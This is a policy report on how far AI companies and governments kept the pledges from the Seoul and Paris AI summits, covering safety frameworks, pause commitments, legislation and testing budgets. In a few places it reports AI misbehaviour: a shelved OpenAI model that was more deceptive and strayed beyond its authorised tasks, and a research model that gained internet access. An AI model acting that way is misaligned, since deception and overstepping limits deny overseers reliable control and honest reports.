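The Seoul pledge probably caused some companies to write safety frameworks, and this is the strongest evidence that any of the international pledges changed company behaviour. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one before the summit. The other nine followed within about ten months, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025. That timing is hard to explain without the Seoul deadline. The EU was drafting its code during the same months, which gave companies another reason to prepare a framework, but the corresponding legal duties did not begin until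 August 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign at Seoul, had no published framework in June 2026. But two companies are a very small comparison group, and both may have declined to sign because they did not want to write a framework.

### What the frameworks contain

Publishing a framework is an early step, and a company can meet the deadline with a weak one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, graded all twelve frameworks against a standard taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their 65 weighted criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who is in charge. For each criterion, they published a score, the passage behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

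Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores are unsurprising when the standard comes from industries with decades of practice, so they also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing answer on every criterion. That score was 51%, almost three times the median.

The gap was widest for governance, where the median score was 20% and the best existing answers combined reached 75%. Companies could close much of it by adopting arrangements long used in other industries, such as making a senior executive responsible for risk. For risk analysis, even the best answers reached only 28%, and no company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Improvement there may have to wait for better science, but it is harder to blame uncertainty about AI for the lack of an internal audit,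 on which seven of the twelve companies scored zero.

The grades apply to documents, so a company that ignored an excellent framework would score well, and one with careful staff but a thin framework would score badly. Stelling and colleagues scored only whether a commitment was present, not how well it would work.

The Future of Life Institute published the newest grades in its July 2026 index. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings and sent them a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in six areas, each deciding how much weight to give each heading. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D- despite having no framework, partly because reviewers gave them credit for their safety teams, so the lowest grades are weak evidence about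 a company's framework.

Both assessments put Anthropic first, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute borrowed its headings on frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has also long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, since their customers can add their own safeguards. This may be a fair complaint about some grades, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised.

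The index also tracks whether companies apply their frameworks. Anthropic and Meta have implemented most of theirs, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are still implementing theirs. These ratings depend heavily on the companies' own accounts, which the institute acknowledges it can't verify.

The index's reviewers found two weaknesses, in measurement and authority, that bear directly on whether a framework could stop a launch. The most direct way to learn whether a model helps novices make a pathogen is to give some of them the model, give others only ordinary tools, and compare how far each group gets. No company had run such a trial on the flagship models in the index. On authority, OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes, and xAI has no procedure that connects a crossed threshold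 to a decision about deployment.

### Decisions to hold back a model

In some cases, a framework has changed what a company did. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. Its framework required stronger protection for such a model, so Anthropic released Opus 4 with filters that block weapons-related answers and tighter security around the model's weights, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The framework changed how the model was released but did not prevent its release. Anthropic had adopted its first framework in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, so the international pledge can't explain much of this change.

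In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

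The Seoul commitments were meant to produce outcomes like this. But the standard Jain cited was the company's own. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since few customers want a system that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. In its other recent act of restraint, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

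The Seoul pledges may still have had an indirect influence. When a company has publicly promised to test its models and act on the results, its safety staff can cite that promise when arguing against a launch date. But OpenAI already had a framework before Seoul, and detecting such an influence would require access to its internal deliberations.

Anthropic's decision of 30 November 2026 is more unusual because it delayed training, which comes before release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against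 misuse improve.

That pause on releases closely resembles the Seoul promise not to deploy a model until safeguards are good enough, so Anthropic's conduct matches its pledge. But the pledge may not have caused the pause. Amodei presented the measures as steps in the company's own plan for pacing development. They came three weeks after the Paris Call, but the Call contains no promise to delay a model.

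The training delay may also have little effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its rivals have not stopped.

Some of the clearest restrictions in 2026 came from the American government and did not depend on companies' voluntary promises. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while officials assessed the model's capabilities. OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July. In June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, under an export-control directive that cited national security.

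### Promises that companies missed or weakened

The most public dispute over the Seoul commitments concerned Google. The company made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish a detailed account of its safety tests until about a month later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google had described the March release as experimental, and it told TIME magazine that it was keeping its commitments.

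Both sides could find support in the Seoul commitments. The companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they assess risks, but they set no date for reporting on an individual model. If the commitments had required a report by the day of a model's release, Google would have been in breach, unless experimental versions were exempt.

The changes to promises about pausing are more serious. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to stop on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic had promised to pause, but in the third version of its framework, from 2026, it promised only to consider pausing, depending partly on what its competitors were doing. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

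Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME in February 2026 that the company would help nobody if it stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. The argument is that if one careful developer pauses, less careful ones will set the pace and the safety norms, and the company that paused will lose the money and advanced models it needs for safety research.

OpenAI had already allowed for a similar exception. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

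These explanations have some force, because withholding a dangerous capability prevents less harm when it is already on sale elsewhere. But when every company reserves the right to follow its rivals, standards can fall without anyone breaking a promise. Suppose three developers each pledge not to release a model that scores above 10 on a shared risk scale unless a competitor has done so. One misjudges its tests and releases a model at 12. The other two may then release models at 12 as well, arguing that they add little to a risk the public already faces. If another misjudgment leads one developer to release a model at 14, the others may follow again. OpenAI's condition that it will stay more protective than its rival would slow this decline, provided that somebody can compare the two companies' safeguards.

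Stelling and colleagues raise the same concern about frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors. They also found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification, and that without a log of changes outsiders can't easily tell an honest correction from a retreat. Companies do make honest corrections, since a threshold written in 2023 may prove impossible to measure. They may also soften their wording for legal reasons, because California can now fine a large developer for violating its own framework, and a framework that promises less is easier to comply with. Competition is the reason companies give most openly, but it is probably not the only one.

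Their more recent statements about pausing contain the same condition. By July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute published its index, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But each made this conditional on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical, verifiable terms. No company offered to go first, and they did not specify what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

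Anthropic complicated this picture in November by delaying training for six weeks without waiting for other developers to do the same. A developer near the front can evidently accept some delay on its own. But this was a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause Anthropic once promised if its safeguards fell short, and none of the four companies has restored its original pledge.

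## How far governments have kept their pledges

In May 2024, ministers meeting in Seoul promised to work on shared risk thresholds. Their promise is easier to track than most government pledges because it was tied to a date, that of the Paris summit in February 2025.

### The Seoul promise on thresholds

Ministers made this promise in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. They also meant to define which capabilities could pose severe risks, and they described two: meaningful help for non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, and a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving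 people or copying itself without permission.

The British co-hosts made this cautious promise sound firmer. The UK government's press release from the close of the summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, said that nations had "signed up to developing proposals" over the coming months. But the ministers named no one to draft the proposals and set aside no money for the work.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, did much of the visible work. In the summer of 2024 it opened a public consultation, *Seeking your views public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. It asked, among other things, whether computing power was a suitable basis for thresholds and what developers should have to do when a system exceeds one. That autumn it worked with researchers from Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI to survey experts.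 The researchers presented preliminary results to an expert group in November, according to a meeting summary from the OECD (2025).

On 7 February 2025, three days before the leaders gathered in Paris, the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute held a panel discussion on risk thresholds for frontier AI. The announcement, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, linked the panel to the ambition in the Seoul statement. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the discussion, explains why the participants found thresholds hard to set. The American aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Frontier AI has few past incidents from which to estimate such a number, and a general-purpose model has so many uses that it is difficult to work out all the risks. Some participants objected that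 nuclear power had also been new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

The panel did not answer the main questions: how to measure each type of threshold, how to build consensus, and what should happen when a developer crosses a threshold. The organisers invited anyone working on these questions to write to the British technology department.

By the Paris summit, the pledge had led to a consultation, a survey and a panel. The signatories could claim to have collaborated as planned, but they had not jointly proposed any thresholds, which was the most important part of the pledge, and the summit adopted none. Because they had called this part only an ambition, failing to achieve it did not break the pledge.

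Scientific uncertainty explains some of this. Six months after the summit, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reported the full results of a survey of 166 experts on 98 statements. The experts disagreed about how to justify a particular threshold, how many levels there should be, and what role computing power should play. Some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool at all.

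But most of the experts surveyed thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that a company should publicly disclose any breach. The survey is an imperfect guide to expert opinion, because fewer than half of the 379 people invited took part, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Even so, it seems that governments could have made a short proposal, without waiting for better science, on who sets thresholds and who must be told about a breach.

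Two and a half years after Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, it still had no definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee, a cross-party group of British MPs, listed this first among ten critical gaps in the country's framework for AI safety.

### Scores across countries

One pledge may be untypical, and researchers have tried to measure compliance more broadly. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has scored the G7's promises since the 1990s. It selects some of the commitments from each summit, in recent years including ones on AI, and follows them until the next. Each of the seven countries and the EU receives +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. The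 group then converts the average into a percentage:

compliance = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

Suppose that five of the eight members score +1, two score 0 and one scores −1. The average is +0.5, which converts to 75%. If all eight had started something but finished nothing, each would score 0 and the group would get 50%, which overstates what they achieved.

The coding is lenient in other respects too. A member gets credit for relevant action whether or not the promise caused it, so the scores measure compliance rather than effectiveness. The one-year window also misses later reversals. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI fell between the G7 summits of May 2023 and June 2024, so it could count towards American compliance for that year. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, too late to lower the score.

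Leaders can also stop repeating a promise. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the G7 leaders adopted nine declarations at Évian in June 2026 but never referred to the Hiroshima AI Process, although its reporting framework had been updated only a month earlier. A scoring method that starts from each summit's new commitments would not count this omission as a failure.

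The Global Index on Responsible AI separates written frameworks from action. For its first edition, in 2024, researchers in 138 countries gathered evidence on 19 topics and scored government frameworks, government actions and the work of non-state groups separately. The index concluded that AI governance does not by itself translate into responsible AI. But the researchers collected evidence only up to November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. Their results therefore describe conditions when governments began making these pledges, and can't show whether any government kept them. Finding that out requires looking at individual countries.

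### The refusals at Paris

The United States had signed the Seoul statement under Biden, but Trump had been in office for three weeks when the Paris summit opened. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge AI risk researcher who attended, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that participating organisations presented companies' safety frameworks and new security threats in hotels around the city, away from the official venue. The Times reported that the United States had insisted that the joint statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.

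Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety," and attacked countries for wanting burdensome regulation. The United States then refused to sign the summit's statement. Britain also refused, but gave nearly the opposite reason. It said that the statement was unclear about global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Some observers suspected the British government of following Washington, which Downing Street denied.

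Neither government had promised to sign the Paris text, so refusing broke no pledge. But the Seoul ministers had chosen the Paris summit as the place to consider thresholds. Nobody had written proposals for them, and any proposals would have found little support there, because the American government was hostile to the subject and the French organisers were more interested in investment.

### American policy after 2023

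Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the main American step towards implementing what governments discussed at Bletchley. It required American developers of systems more advanced than any at the time to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, as Ritchie and colleagues describe. Because an executive order needs no vote in Congress, Biden was able to act quickly, and Trump was able to revoke the order on his first day in office. By then, the Commerce Department had not finished the detailed rules for regular reporting that it had proposed in September 2024.

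The change of government was the immediate cause of the reversal. The new administration saw the previous rules as an obstacle to staying ahead of China, and it wanted companies and public agencies to adopt AI faster. In December 2025 Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a policy of minimal regulation, according to *The gap between AI rules and AI reality*, a commentary from Diplo, a foundation that trains diplomats.

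The administration partly changed direction on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order sets up a classified process for deciding which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or advance approval.

This only partly resembles the Bletchley agreement that states should test new models before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing. The only purpose it gives for the 30 days is to identify whether a model is covered. The Treasury and two security agencies lead the work, while NIST, the standards agency that houses the government's AI testing centre, is only consulted. The centre has its own agreements with developers, and it is unclear whether these will connect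 with the arrangements under the order.

Biden's 2023 order required developers to report to the government, which would have relied largely on their own accounts of their tests. Under Trump's 2026 order, officials may get the model itself if the developer agrees. A company could therefore give the government more than it would have under Biden's order, or refuse and give nothing.

The administration has been more forceful in individual cases. The Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in the same month as the executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. Three days after that executive order, Trump directed agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The American government is evidently willing to restrain developers when it sees a security interest, but it has been unwilling to bind itself or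 the companies to a general rule that sets out in advance when it will step in.

The United States has also changed its international commitments. In June 2026, it signed a joint statement in Washington with 34 other countries in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour government promised more AI regulation than its predecessor but did not legislate either. Before the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had said that his government would not rush to regulate. Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, called this "not good enough" and demanded binding requirements. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, it committed to establishing suitable legislation in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, but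 no bill followed.

Kyle, by then the minister responsible, said the companies were spending more on innovation than the British state and called for "a sense of humility" in dealing with them. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the government feared losing investment, particularly from the United States, because AI companies can easily move elsewhere. Sunak's government had already worried about stifling innovation, so the change of party affected what was promised more than the reasoning behind it.

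Andy Burnham's government, which took over in 2026, has sent mixed signals. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying in September that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". That framework is a collection of laws on subjects such as data protection, competition and product safety. Two days earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had called the law "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and noted that no single body coordinates it.

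According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, justified not introducing a bill by telling a party conference event that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that this overstated the position. Training on unlicensed material may infringe copyright, but that usually exposes a developer to a civil lawsuit and does not amount to a ban. The limits Narayan cited would also do little about models trained abroad, which are the ones British people and companies mostly use.

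In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) argued for caution about new laws. He said early nineteenth-century laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. That began to change in 1833, when Parliament created an inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but added that no country could address the challenges alone.

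The example of the 1833 factory inspectors supports building up expertise, but they were also backed by a law, which Britain's AI Security Institute is not. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to a model before release, or any action when its assessment differs from the company's. Britain promised at Bletchley to test models, and has therefore kept that promise only as far as developers allow.

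Britain may still get a more modest law through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to which the government proposed adding a new clause in October. Smith (2026), in a critical opinion piece titled *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament passes such a clause, Britain could gain a legal power to test models without introducing the bill that Labour promised.

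British ministers have meanwhile ruled out going further alone. On 30 November, Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government wants common safeguards through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, before it introduces a dedicated AI law.

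On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed an AI law, and that testing before release should not become a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also fear that creating a new regulator could lead the institute to lose its early access to American systems. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

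### Europe postpones its own deadline

The EU had gone furthest in turning principles into law. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and two years later the main duties were due to apply to high-risk systems, which are used in sensitive decisions such as whom to hire, who gets credit and who receives welfare. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The EU adopted the final version in 2026, deferring the high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027, for most of the uses just mentioned.

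Missing standards were the most concrete cause. The Act sets requirements for companies, such as adequate accuracy and human oversight, and leaves the technical detail to standards. A company that follows the official standards can presume it complies. Diplo reports that the two bodies writing them missed their 2025 deadline. Without the standards, every company would have had to work out its own method and hope regulators accepted it.

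The authorities were not ready either. Many member states missed their August 2025 deadline for naming the agencies that would enforce the Act. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for issuing guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and by then it had proposed the delay.

The missing standards made some delay hard to avoid, but political pressure probably made it easier to choose a long one. Diplo is probably too generous in attributing the postponement to institutional failure rather than a deliberate change of direction. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Commission insisted that it would keep to the timetable but changed its mind within months, at a time when European leaders were increasingly worried about falling behind the United States and China.

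The delay has little direct bearing on severe risks. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which cover the frontier systems discussed at the summits, stayed on their original schedule, and its transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. The EU has therefore kept more of its promises on frontier AI than the Omnibus might suggest. Still, the delay shows how much work remains after a law passes, even for a wealthy institution with thousands of officials and years of notice.

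### South Korea and Japan

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after hosting the Seoul summit and less than two weeks after the National Assembly impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol. The law took effect in January 2026 under Yoon's successor. A new Korean president who disliked the Act would have needed a majority in the Assembly to repeal it, whereas in the United States the president could revoke the 2023 order alone, and did.

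Korea's Act covers both safety and industrial policy. It requires the government to support AI research, data centres and training. Companies must label AI-generated content, manage risks in areas such as health care, and assess the risks of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The last duty is close to what ministers discussed at Seoul. But the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year, so in Korea, too, enforcement lags behind the rules.

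Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025, contains no fines. It created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise the companies involved. The government argued that Japan was lagging in both developing and using AI, and that many of its people felt uneasy about the technology.

Fear of falling behind in AI gave the United States and the United Kingdom a reason to avoid legislation, and the European Union a reason to postpone it. In South Korea and Japan, the same fear helped AI laws pass, because legislators had combined a few safeguards with a lot of support for industry. Passing an AI law is therefore weak evidence that a government has carried out its safety pledges.

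### Do the reasons for holding back stand up?

American officials argue that regulation slows innovation and adoption. It can do so because compliance takes money and staff, approval takes time, and a company may drop a product if it is unsure how a regulator will interpret a rule. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, the White House adviser Katie Strickland again emphasised adoption and economic growth.

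Research on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives this argument some support. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, found that the law drove about a third of the available apps out of Google's store and that the number of new apps fell by half. Effects this large should worry anyone designing rules for the whole AI industry.

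Evidence from the GDPR is less useful for predicting the effects of rules for frontier AI. The GDPR applies to almost every business that handles personal data, including a student who publishes one app without a lawyer. A rule limited to the most capable models would apply to a handful of companies, and a month of testing costs them little compared with training a model. The delay may hurt them more, since rivals release new models every few weeks. California has required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and companies based there have kept releasing models at a rapid pace. But publishing a document is a light requirement, so this is little evidence of how mandatory testing would affect them.

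The evidence on how regulation affects AI adoption is thinner. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that safety rules would speed up adoption, because people and businesses will not take up AI that they don't trust. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, but those estimates don't measure whether regulation would raise or lower adoption. Neither the committee nor the American government has produced good evidence on that.

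Reynolds's fear of losing access is better supported. In 2024, Meta kept an image-handling model out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and Britain is a much smaller market. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept selling their leading models in the EU since duties for general-purpose models began to apply there in August 2025. The risk probably depends on what a law requires. A company might well leave a small market over a long approval process, but it would be unlikely to leave over a duty to report serious incidents. Britain can also lose access without passing any law, because the US government can restrict exports of American models, as it did with Fable 5.

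The claim that no country can act alone applies well to a limit on capabilities, since a country that imposed one could lose ground to its rivals without making the world much safer. But a government can protect whistleblowers by law or define unacceptable risk by itself, so the claim applies poorly to those measures. Waiting for an international agreement is also partly circular, since the Paris Call's clause on safety standards depends on national authorities setting or recognising those standards first.

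## Shortages of money, staff and access, and what outside help achieves

A government that has promised to evaluate frontier AI needs staff, computing power and early access to models. It also needs the legal authority to require that access, and regulators or purchasing departments that can use the results. Britain has the staff but cannot legally require access. The EU can, but it relies partly on contractors. Most other countries have neither the staff nor the authority.

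### What a test requires

To test whether a new model could break into a bank's network, officials need staff to build a realistic network for it to attack and give it suitable tools, because a badly equipped model looks weaker than it is. The staff then have to study what the model did. IFP, a Washington think tank that has estimated the cost of this work, describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether it solved a problem properly, tried every possible answer, or failed because the question was faulty.

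Qualified technical staff are expensive. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 per technical employee at the American testing centre, or about $350,000 with overheads, and expects senior researchers to cost more than the usual federal pay ceiling.

Britain's AI Security Institute warned in July that low-budget tests may understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Models often do better when they can work on a problem for longer, so a test that cuts them off early to save computing power may miss a dangerous ability. A poorly funded institute could then reassure a government when it should have warned it.

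A tester who can only send a model questions sees only its answers. Some newer methods examine the model's internal activity, for instance by training a detector on it to judge whether the model is being honest, but outsiders can use them on a closed model only if the developer gives them access to that activity. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 experts from around the world, found that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

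In Britain and the United States this access is voluntary. Tanner and colleagues report that the American centre agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 to evaluate their models before release, and that it already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models and fine developers that refuse.

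Someone must also be able to act on the findings. A bank regulator could tell banks to fix a weakness, or a ministry could decline to buy a model, but only if they learn of the danger in time and have staff who understand it. IFP describes how poorly prepared the US government was when Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, both much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks on their own. The White House hastily set up a task force, and financial officials called an impromptu meeting with bank chiefs. Weeks later, the agency that defends American critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos.

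### Budgets and staff

Britain founded its institute with £100 million over two years, which Chatham House, a London think tank, says is less than the major AI companies spend in a week. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so the task is less hopeless than that comparison suggests. By 2025 the institute put its budget at £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for it (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of DSIT, the British technology department.

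The American centre has much less money. It had about $15 million in the 2026 budget year, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more, notes that NIST as a whole received $1.85 billion. At IFP's cost per employee, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if the centre spent it all on staff.

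IFP estimates that the centre would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations, and $84 million to do everything the Trump administration assigns it in the AI Action Plan, including setting standards and monitoring foreign models.

Two of IFP's assumptions seem to make its estimate too low, even though IFP wants the centre to grow and so has a reason to estimate high. Its method leaves only about $6 million of the $84 million for computing. It also assumes that a test can last for many years before it needs a major update, but the United Nations panel reports that models already score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests and may have memorised the answers to others.

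| Body | Money | Staff | Can it demand access to a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year in 2025, with £120 million more announced in 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About $15 million in 2026 | About 43 at most, estimated from its budget | No |
| EU AI Office | No comparable figure for testing | Over 125 in 2025, across all its work | Yes, through the Commission |
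| Kenya | No public figure | No public figure | No |

The EU figures are hard to compare with the others. The AI Office's staff also promote AI research and help companies. In 2025 the Commission sought contractors to help it evaluate severe risks, for about €9 million. Chatham House mentions €1 billion for implementing and enforcing the AI Act, but the Act covers far more than frontier models.

Kenya belongs to the International Network of safety institutes, but Sengupta notes that it has far less capacity than other members, and no budget or headcount for frontier testing there appears to be public. Even IFP's basic version, at $26 million, would be a heavy burden. Kenya's national budget is roughly $33 billion, and the same share of the US federal budget would be more than $5 billion. Local salaries are lower, but a Kenyan who can evaluate frontier models can also apply for jobs in London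 or San Francisco.

Kenya and the United States both have too few testers, but the American shortage is a choice, because only Kenya would need outside help to pay for more. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January that the centre could "benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The administration has asked to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by about 14% (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). A draft House bill would authorise $100 million a year for three years, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money (Tech Jack Solutions, *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*).

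### Where the computing power is

In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers and China had 15%, according to the United Nations panel. All other countries together had 10%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave the same shares for the two leaders in April 2025, so both estimates probably come from the same data. The estimates cover only machines that researchers know about, and a country may host a supercomputer that a foreign company controls.

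*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites Oxford researchers who found that only 32 countries host data centres suitable for advanced AI work and more than 150 have none. American and Chinese companies run over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI.

A lack of domestic computing power affects a government's control over testing more than the cost. Developers need enormous computing power to train a frontier model, but a tester only has to run the finished one and can rent machines or use the developer's. However, a government that tests foreign models on foreign machines needs permission to use both from companies and the governments that regulate them. Even the American government mostly relies on private machines, since the public sector's share of AI supercomputing had fallen below 20% by 2025.

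### What governments asked for at the UN

More than 1,500 organisations and governments sent written submissions to the UN before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first.

The ranking is easy to overinterpret. The form, which can be seen in the OECD's submission (2026), offered seven themes and let each respondent choose up to four, so a government could pick both capacity building and safety. It asked about priorities for action "by your entity", and the OECD said it had based its choices on what it could contribute. A government that chose capacity building may have meant that it could offer training or that it needed training. According to Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, more than half of the submissions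 came from Asia and Africa. Civil society groups sent more than any other type of respondent.

Still, the result fits what many poorer countries have said for years, and it suggests a possible bargain. Rich governments that worry about severe risks want other countries to report incidents, test models and enforce common rules, while poorer governments want computing power, skills and money. Each side could make its contribution conditional on the other's. For example, a country could receive funds for a testing team once it had agreed to share the team's findings.

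Some groups are already setting out terms. In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum calls for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements under which every country has duties but richer ones have greater duties. GSA (2026), a group of Global South organisations, wants a Global Fund on AI and a way to track where the money goes. Governments that dislike the terms may find other partners, such as China's planned World AI Cooperation Organization.

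If the safety commitments in this bargain are vague and the aid is concrete, donors will pay for data centres and get only another declaration in return. But if donors promise aid as vaguely as the New Delhi signatories did, poorer countries will take on reporting duties they can't afford. Both the aid and the safety commitments would therefore need amounts, dates and someone to check them.

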